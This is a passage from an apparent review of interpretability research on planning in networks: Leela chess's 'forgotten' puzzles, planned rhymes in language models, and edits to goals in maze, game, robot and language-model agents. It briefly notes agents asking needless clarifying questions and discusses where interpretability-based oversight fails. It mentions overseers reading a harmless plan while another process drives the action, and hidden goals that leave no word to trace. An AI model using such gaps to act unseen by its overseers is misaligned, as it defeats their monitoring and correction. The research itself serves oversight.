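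These readings can mislead, because training fits the policy head only to the last layer's activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in some small language models, the logit lens gives a very high probability at many layers to the word just read. Researchers can train a translator for each layer to correct such faults, but the translator learns to reproduce the network's final answer, so it would tend to hide a layer's disagreement with that answer. Sandmann and colleagues instead tested the readings by using them to choose moves in a chess tournament. The ratings rose from 351 for the input to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the complete network.

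In one puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen gives check and forces mate on the next move. Every other move loses.

| Reading taken after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer solves it but the final output doesn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For the forgotten set, they also required that the network assign a probability above 50% to each later winning move once the earlier ones had been played.

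### Whether look-ahead found the forgotten moves

Because the network is read at every layer, some solutions could appear by luck or through a crude preference for captures. In the example, the winning capture already had 46% after the first layer, which is probably too early for look-ahead to explain it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

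The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching random squares, which was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, removing the one weight in L12H12 lowered the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still raising the probability of a move the network didn't choose.

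It is harder to show that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. In 2,068 of the puzzles with look-ahead, the correct move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Removing the L12H12 weight changed the top choice in 29.9% of these puzzles, while removing all the head's other weights changed it in 9.8%. Removing both the L12H12 weight and a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, I think there is much stronger evidence that look-ahead contributes to these solutions than that it accounts for most of them.

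The solutions also tend to disappear very late. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each square separately. After the last attention sublayer, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles were still solved. Only the final feed-forward sublayer comes after that, so it must override the solution in most forgotten puzzles.

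### A preference for safe moves

The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. The network played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe moves, which would help it in most games but mislead it when the winning move looks reckless.

To measure this preference, they used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change a feature on average:

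average change = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the feature)

For example, if a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, the average change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. In the later layers, the average shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

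The researchers then steered the network against this preference, using directions calculated from ordinary games. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had missed before but lost 129 others, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The recovery rates imply that about 450 puzzles in this set were forgotten, so the problem isn't confined to positions picked for difficulty.

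The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore lost solutions. It may simply favour aggressive moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles. But when the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the benefit for recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer, as expected if the steering had weakened the override. They don't claim to know how the network implements its preference for safety.

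The training objective doesn't easily explain the override either. Leela's policy learns to match how often the engine's search visits each move. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution.

### When a correct reading gives a wrong prediction

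If an overseer read the winning line in the network's middle layers in the example and predicted that it would take on f1, the prediction would be wrong even though the reading was correct, because another process decides the move. In terms of the five tests, the researchers have located a plan and shown that it influences behaviour, but something else important also drives the choice.

The overseer could avoid this mistake for a single move by checking the final output, but that doesn't help with predicting later moves or behavior in new situations. The mistake could also be more serious than a missed checkmate. An overseer might find a harmless plan inside an agent and approve it, while a habit nobody has looked for determines the action. Language-model agents have a similar gap between value and choice.

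The forgotten puzzles also make it harder to say when a plan drives behaviour. Patching and ablation can show that a plan clearly affects a move's probability even when that probability is too low for the network to play the move.

### Adding the search back

A planner built from separate parts can avoid this gap if the code that acts receives only the search's result. If engineers added a rule to the grid planner that keeps the agent away from cells next to walls, the rule could override the route. But they could read the rule in the code and record every time it applied.

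Leela's full engine comes close to this arrangement. At each step, its search follows the move with the highest score,

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average value found below the move so far, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that grows slowly during the search. When the search ends, the engine plays the most visited move.

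This lets a good result outweigh a low initial probability. In the example, the value output gives a 96% chance of losing before the queen moves, but a 99.8% chance of winning after it takes on f1. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, including 40 to the losing queen move and one to the winning capture, with *c* at 1.7 and the final policy's probabilities. The losing move scores about −0.99 + 0.15 = −0.84 and the winning one about 1.00 + 0.49 = 1.49, so the search will keep returning to the capture.

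Sandmann and colleagues tested the engine with different limits on how many positions it could search. They also tested a version that took its policy from the second-to-last layer, before most of the override happens.

| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
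| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrects nearly all the errors if it has enough time. With a limit of eight positions, the normal engine still misses almost half the forgotten puzzles, because the policy directs the search toward other moves. The search can also fail if the value output for the winning position is wrong. Separating the search from the network therefore doesn't remove the effects of learned preferences, but it does leave a record of which moves the engine examined and what value it gave them, and people can inspect the rule for choosing among them.

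### What interpretability adds here

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the researchers used it to find the override and partly undo it. Ordinary testing would have shown only that the network failed these puzzles, and people might have concluded that it couldn't find the right move. The researchers showed that much of the solution was already present in the network, and used their explanation to choose an intervention that recovered most of the lost puzzles. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, although they tested the cause in only one.

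Although the final layer discards some solutions, it supplies many others, so the override isn't simply a fault to remove. On the solved puzzles, the second-to-last layer's policy chose the right first move only 76.7% of the time without search, and the final layer corrected the rest.

The researchers could tell these cases apart because every puzzle came with its answer. An overseer usually has no such answer, and disagreement between layers isn't much of a warning by itself. In this network's middle layers, the ranking of moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking, even in ordinary games. An overseer who saw the later layers drop a promising move would still have to work out whether the move was right.

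## Planned rhymes in language models

A rhyming couplet, unlike most text, has something close to a chess puzzle's known solution. The end of the first line limits how the second can end, and a language model has to write several other words before it reaches the rhyme.

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break) at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

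### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject combining at the last word. But when they drew an attribution graph for "rabbit", they found important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph showed these steps:

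1. At the end of "grab it", the model activates features for words that rhyme with "it" and similar sounds.
2. At the line break, these activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features activate others that make the model write "rabbit".

Attribution graphs can miss a lot, so the researchers tested this one by changing the model's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words there and added a "green" feature from a different poem, "green" became a likely last word. The same edit had no effect at the other tokens they tried.

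The edits also changed the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", without "like". This is the strongest evidence of planning in the study, because the edit would not have changed earlier words if the model used its stored rhyme only at the last word.

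In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure measures how well the edit works, not how often the model plans. Without injection, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their transcoder had no features for the words it planned. An overseer would want to know which, because the second case is much more worrying.

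The injected words also broke the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the "green" edit produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to "green" naturally but doesn't rhyme with "light". In another poem, the "rabbit" edit gave a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions, because they lead to the final "rabbit" and to the "like" before it.

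They require both conditions because weaker evidence can be misleading. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead, although the task needs no plan. Or a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent Austin at the word "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

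Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already applied a similar standard to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. They looked for a feature that pointed to a later word. Suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test at any point in the line. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where the researchers think cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion (from "had to grab"). Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. However, the test could miss a plan if no single feature pointed to the planned word or if the plan didn't affect the next token.

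### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) used a method that takes much less compute and doesn't need a transcoder. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they had Claude write 105 first lines and used 85 of them to calculate steering directions. To change an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of line and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

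Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's candidate rhymes appeared, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The paper calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with one billion parameters. Successfully steering the last word's rhyme is weak evidence for this, because a model that doesn't plan ahead could produce the same result. It could generate most of the second line without representing an ending, then use information from the first line to choose a rhyme at the last word. Steering would have changed that information, so the rhyme would change too.

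Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. In one couplet, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". To test a line like this, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. If the line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes. Every model did better than chance, and the results were about the same for lines written under steering as for ordinary ones.

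This is good evidence that the words before a rhyme make the rhyme more likely, but it doesn't show how early the model started preparing for it. Almost anyone would complete "bathed in a golden" with "light", and the model may have started preparing for that word only a few tokens earlier.

In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced much of the effect to two attention heads. In four couplets, they left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs the heads would have had under steering. This recovered 59–93% of steering's effect on which of two continuations the model preferred. At every step of the second line, both heads read from the last word of the first line and the line break, but they contribute significantly only at certain positions, usually towards the end.

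The stored information seems to be mostly the sound of the rhyme rather than a particular word. Steering towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models.

### How "accountant" leads to "an"

The clearest evidence of backward planning in open models comes from a task where the model plans only one word beyond the next one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models an example about a biologist, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must then choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on a noun it hasn't written yet.

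Qwen-3 14B correctly writes "an" before "accountant". In its attribution graph, the description activates features for accountants and accounting at the word "is". These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", and those features activate others that promote "an".

The 14-billion-parameter model used "an" for more than 80% of the nouns that need it, while the two smallest models always used "a". Setting the planning features to zero made correct answers less likely for "an" nouns. Multiplying the features by five made the right answer much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Multiplying random features didn't help. These changes made little difference for nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

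The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than through a direct link that exists because the two words often occur together. When the researchers boosted the "accountant" features and froze all the others, so that only the direct effect remained, the boost was as likely to make "an" less probable as more probable.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. To address this, the researchers used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model needs "is" because the next word is "1". They found similar planning features, and the model is unlikely to treat "is 1 dog" as a single word. Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but failed to use the answer early enough to choose "is". A Spanish version with "el" and "la" mostly failed, because the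 models had few planning features for it.

Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect by steering. When they steered models towards answering "heart" to a question about an eye, the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the answer. The choice of article shifted as expected in all 23 models.

The researchers also tried a question about 7 keys, of which 4 were lost. Steering at the question mark made Gemma3 27B write "is" in 93% of runs and the wrong answer, "1", in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb can't explain the changed answer. But this was a favourable example, since steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9% of the time across their test questions.

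### Little preparation in Qwen's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the Qwen models on 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The attribution graphs suggest that the model did little planning when it began the second line. Features that signal the approaching end of a line became active about halfway through. They directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which brought features for the "-ayed" sound forward into the second. When the researchers amplified the end-of-line signals near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two tokens early.

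To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers kept steering the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete either its original unfinished line or the one it had written under steering. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from both.

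The steered lines differed from the originals, and in the larger models the difference was more than random variation would explain. So changing a plan can change the words that follow without making them suit the new plan. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for one particular word that became active a little early, for example before "in the night". They consider these features candidates for planning a short phrase.

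### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models use the rhyme information that probes can find at the line break. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyming word clearly better from the line break than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

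They then used activation patching to test whether this information affects the model's output. One pair of first lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fright" line but replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" run. The patch counted as a success if the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives success rates for patching every layer at one position.

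| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the line break clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B. An auditor who relied on probes would also have reported a planned rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but editing it would have had almost no effect.

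The researchers patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the line break worked best at layer 33, with a 63% success rate (95% confidence interval 48–78%). Patching the last word worked well in early layers but much worse after about layer 30. The paper calls this a handoff from the last word to the line break.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When only these heads carried the new rhyme, the success rate was 57%, about 90% of the 63% peak. That 90% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In a simpler version of the test, patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, so a researcher who checked heads individually would have missed the mechanism.

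The last word also seems to keep a usable copy of the rhyme after the handoff to the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from reading the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed and prepared its rhymes well unless they blocked both. Erasing the rhyme only at the line break would therefore understate the line break's role. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the rhyme at the line break in normal use, or only responds when somebody inserts a different one.

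### Why the papers seem to disagree

At face value, the papers reach very different conclusions. One describes planning as universal, another finds that large Qwen models seldom plan far ahead, and a third finds the handoff in only one of 14 models. Much of the difference comes from what each test required.

| Study | Models tested on couplets | What the test looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
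| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a specific word at the line break | Found in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature that affects the next token, later tokens and the rhyme | None in the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | A changed rhyme, and a line that suits it | Found in all models, but only two model sizes responded strongly at the line break |
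| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | A changed rhyme, and a line that makes it easier to reach | The rhyme changed in larger models, with little preparation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | A changed rhyme after patching at the line break | Clear only in Gemma-3-27B |

The two groups' results mostly agree where they tested the same model at the same position. Steering and patching both show that Gemma3 27B uses the line break, and both have little effect there in Qwen and Llama. The patching study didn't include Gemma2 9B, the other model that responded to steering at the line break.

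The studies disagree about whether Qwen prepares for a rhyme in advance. Maar and colleagues found that the second line alone makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen found that a steered line gives no extra help to a model that is still being steered. A small amount of preparation in the last few words could produce both results. Also, many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", are related in meaning. A direction calculated from lines that end in them might make a poem more about light and darkness, so that its words suit the rhyme even if the model isn't planning for the sound.

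Both groups also found that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. The two heads in Gemma2 9B matter mainly near the end, and Qwen's end-of-line features retrieve the sound when the line is well under way. These open models therefore probably keep the rhyme available from the start and prepare for it, if at all, over the last few words. Haiku did more, at least in the carrot couplet. It had specific words ready at the line break, and they affected the word "like", three words before the rhyme.

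It isn't clear why Haiku differs. It might be larger or have been trained differently, or the researchers might have seen more because their transcoder had 30 million features. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model uses the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because the model is closed.

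Training may matter more. During ordinary pre-training, a model receives the correct earlier words from the training text. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they must continue from their own earlier words, including any mistakes. None of these studies tested this, but if they are right, results from small open models could understate how much newer systems plan.

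### How far ahead models plan in other text

Rhymes may be an unusually favourable case. Ma and Rui also trained probes on general text, and these did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than guesses based on how common each token was. Probes did much better on their couplets, where the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

An accurate probe may still not reveal a plan. In 2025, Dong and colleagues reported that probes could predict which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story before a model wrote that sentence. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. Most continuations kept their original animal, perhaps because the rest of the prompt already suggested it. The words before the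 animal also showed little sign that the model was preparing for it. For instance, one model introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious.

Planning is more useful in programming, because an early symbol can commit a model to a particular solution. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve and found that it planned in some cases and improvised in others, sometimes within the same program. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which the programming language numbers 1. It wrote a comma to introduce the sorting rule, and the "1" came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

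That fits their definition of planning, but the earliest feature they identified was at the word "sorted" in the first layer, where the model had done very little computation. The feature might reflect a general association between sorting and the number 1, which the model would have regardless of what this program required. The researchers also excluded cases where the later token had already appeared in the prompt, because a feature for it might only reflect that earlier appearance.

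Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how far ahead small models plan without training a probe for each fact. They compressed the activations for the prompt into one code, *a*, and the activations behind a later token into another, *b*. They then calculated the mutual information between the two,

*I* = sum over all pairs of codes of *p*(*a*, *b*) log[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

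where *p* is how often a code or pair of codes occurs. The result is zero if one code gives no information about the other.

This value fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead for sentences from an artificial grammar, where the nearest words largely determine what can come next. It stayed high for a route-finding task. On short routes with two stops between start and goal, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second stop than about the first. The researchers think the models may work backwards from the goal.

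Each route-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, a model trained in the usual way had 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45. So the models retain some information about alternatives when the task involves them. But the measure is a correlation, so it can't show that a model compared the routes or used this information.

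### What a planned word leaves out

Even in Haiku, a planned word corresponds to only a small part of the grid planner from the first section. It is a target about one line ahead, like a single cell the agent will reach. The planned word doesn't contain the requirement that the line rhyme, which the model also needs. When the researchers replaced the target with "green", the model wrote a line that led to "green" and didn't rhyme. A program with a separate rhyming rule would have rejected the new target.

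The features at the line break include two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", so Haiku represents more than one possible ending. But nobody has shown that it works out a line for each and compares them, as a search procedure would. The experiments don't show a world model either. The "rabbit" feature indicates how the line will probably end, but not whether the model predicts the poem's effect on a reader.

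This limits how useful the method could be for oversight, because an overseer would mostly be looking for aims that no single word reveals. In the rhyme experiments, researchers know which word to explain and can trace its causes back through the network. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may not produce a word to trace. They suggest starting from a broader action instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to that action, and few have tried this so far. A later section covers a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences, including activations from the same kind of couplet.

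## Editing goals inside trained networks

A planned rhyme sets a target only one line ahead. An overseer would want to edit a goal that directs a long series of actions, without changing what the system knows or how well it acts. In a planner built from separate parts, this is the easiest edit to make. Researchers have attempted it inside trained maze solvers, game-playing agents, a robot controller and language models.

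### Ten edited actions or one edited goal

An overseer who can't find a network's goal could edit its actions one at a time. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different next action 88.1% of the time by editing the channels for box and agent movement. If ten such edits are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.881¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

About seven in ten of these ten-step routes would go wrong somewhere. For a 95% chance of ten successes, each edit would have to work about 99.5% of the time. The actual failure rate is higher, because a new route needs particular actions and the 88.1% success rate includes edits that led to any alternative action. The earlier probe edits produced a particular direction 49.3% of the time, and at that rate ten edits would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

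The chance that all ten edits succeed depends heavily on the independence assumption. It could be as high as 88.1% if failures cluster in a few difficult levels, since the edits would then tend to succeed or fail together, or as low as zero if failures are spread across as many routes as possible. The experiment tested single actions, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

When a researcher changes the goal variable in an explicit planner, the planner recomputes the whole route, so only one edit can fail. Editing a network's real goal representation would also keep errors from compounding across steps. Even if the researcher had to reapply the edit at every step, the network would compute each action from the same new goal.

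### The cheese in the maze

The best-known attempt is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which describes a network with 3.5 million parameters that is given a picture of a maze and moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. An earlier team had trained it with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted which way it went with 82.4% accuracy. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

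About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 that track the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. Where the routes split, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they must also carry something else.

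The researchers then wrote in a position by hand. They set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To score these edits, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the steps along it:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. A score of 0.647 on a ten-step path means the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, although it might still arrive after a detour.

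The edits worked less well in larger mazes and when the target square was further from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

They also calculated a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If these vectors controlled how strongly the network steered the mouse towards each target, adding and subtracting them should both have had an effect.

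The cheese vector may instead control whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Mini and colleagues favour this explanation because subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Also, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The 11 channels, too, may represent the cheese's perceived location rather than a goal. In this maze, changing either one would have the same result. But someone who wanted the mouse to look for water instead would need to change the goal, and the experiments don't show where to do that.

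### Agents with known goals

Researchers can set a stricter test by training agents on several goals they chose. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described building small networks with known rewards inside them to see whether probes could find those rewards. He found very easily how the first networks planned, so he judged them unrealistic and turned to Sokoban. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes an agent that trained alternately on picking up a blue key and a purple one, and soon did well at both. It outlines a plan to move the goal from one version of the agent to another, but reports only the training.

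*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the cheese experiments to a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The network used the same channels for all four objects, at different levels of activation. In a cross-shaped maze where the agent could take any object first, it took the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time. The best results for the red key were lower, at 52% in that layer and 75% in another. According to the paper, it is difficult to predict which number will lead to which object, so the edit depends more on trial and error than on reading the goal.

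Another edit in the same network set the activations for three arms of the maze to zero, and the agent always went into the fourth. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. The edit changed where the agent went without changing which object it sought.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a more negative result for a transformer with about five million parameters that played Craftax, a game based on Minecraft. Probes on the transformer's activations predicted its likely goals well, but probes on the raw game state did equally well. Steering with the activation probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

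The researcher then trained copies of the agent on narrow rewards, such as killing cows, and transplanted some of their changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the copy. The edit is small, but it requires first training a copy on the new goal. The transplanted weights seemed to strengthen reflexes tied to one goal. The researcher found no common set of weights that could hold an arbitrary goal, which the proposal to "retarget the search" needs.

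In the discussion of *Trying to isolate objectives*, one participant expected most small agents to have no explicit objective, because simple heuristics are enough for them. If so, these failures are weak evidence about larger systems that do search. The failures do suggest that editing a goal requires a more complete understanding of the network than monitoring does. Someone who can read only a few features may still notice a worrying one, but to redirect the agent they would need to find everything that sets its goal.

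### Goals given in words

Larger models often receive their goal as text, so researchers at least know where it enters. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked in simulation with π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". With the best settings, the robot moved the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs. Swapping in random features never had this effect.

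Each run required a whole series of movements, so this is good evidence that editing a goal can avoid the compounding failures of editing actions. But settings that worked in one direction often failed in the other. Swapping 16 features per word worked in all 20 runs from stove to cabinet but in only 8 from cabinet to stove, while swapping a larger set worked in only 8 runs from stove to cabinet but in all 20 from cabinet to stove. A simpler method, adding twice the average difference between the two words' activations, worked in 8 to 10 runs out of 10.

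The edit also has to come early. Replacing the goal word's activations worked up to layer 6 of 17 when the instructions differed in the bowl's location, and up to layer 2 when they named different objects. Also replacing the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images made the edit work up to layer 13. The model seems to copy the goal to other positions, after which changing the original word has little effect.

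The researchers used only scenes where the robot needed its instruction. In one standard set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction. The new goals were also tasks the robot could already do when asked, so anyone could have selected them by changing the instruction, but an overseer would most want to edit a goal that nobody wrote down.

Arghal and colleagues patched the language-model agent that crossed text grids to try to move the agent or its goal. The agent's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the action. Patching a single layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. They call these experiments preliminary.

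Other researchers have had more success editing a single decision. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that asked unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft for Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though there was only one. In new cases, steering at one layer turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions, depending on the model. In four of the five model families, the activations already encoded that the request was clear, but editing that information had no effect on the decision. A researcher who assumed that the agent was confused would therefore have edited the wrong representation.

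### Side effects of editing facts

Editing facts in language models has a longer history, which shows that an edit can make the intended change and still cause other problems. Methods from 2022 and 2023, such as ROME and MEMIT, find the layers that supply a fact and change some of the weights in those layers. If an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy and still say that it is made of iron.

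Models often fail the first requirement. Zavattari and colleagues report that researchers keep finding that edits do not spread to related facts. They also point out that editing methods rewrite one association, whereas an agent's decision depends on its whole context.

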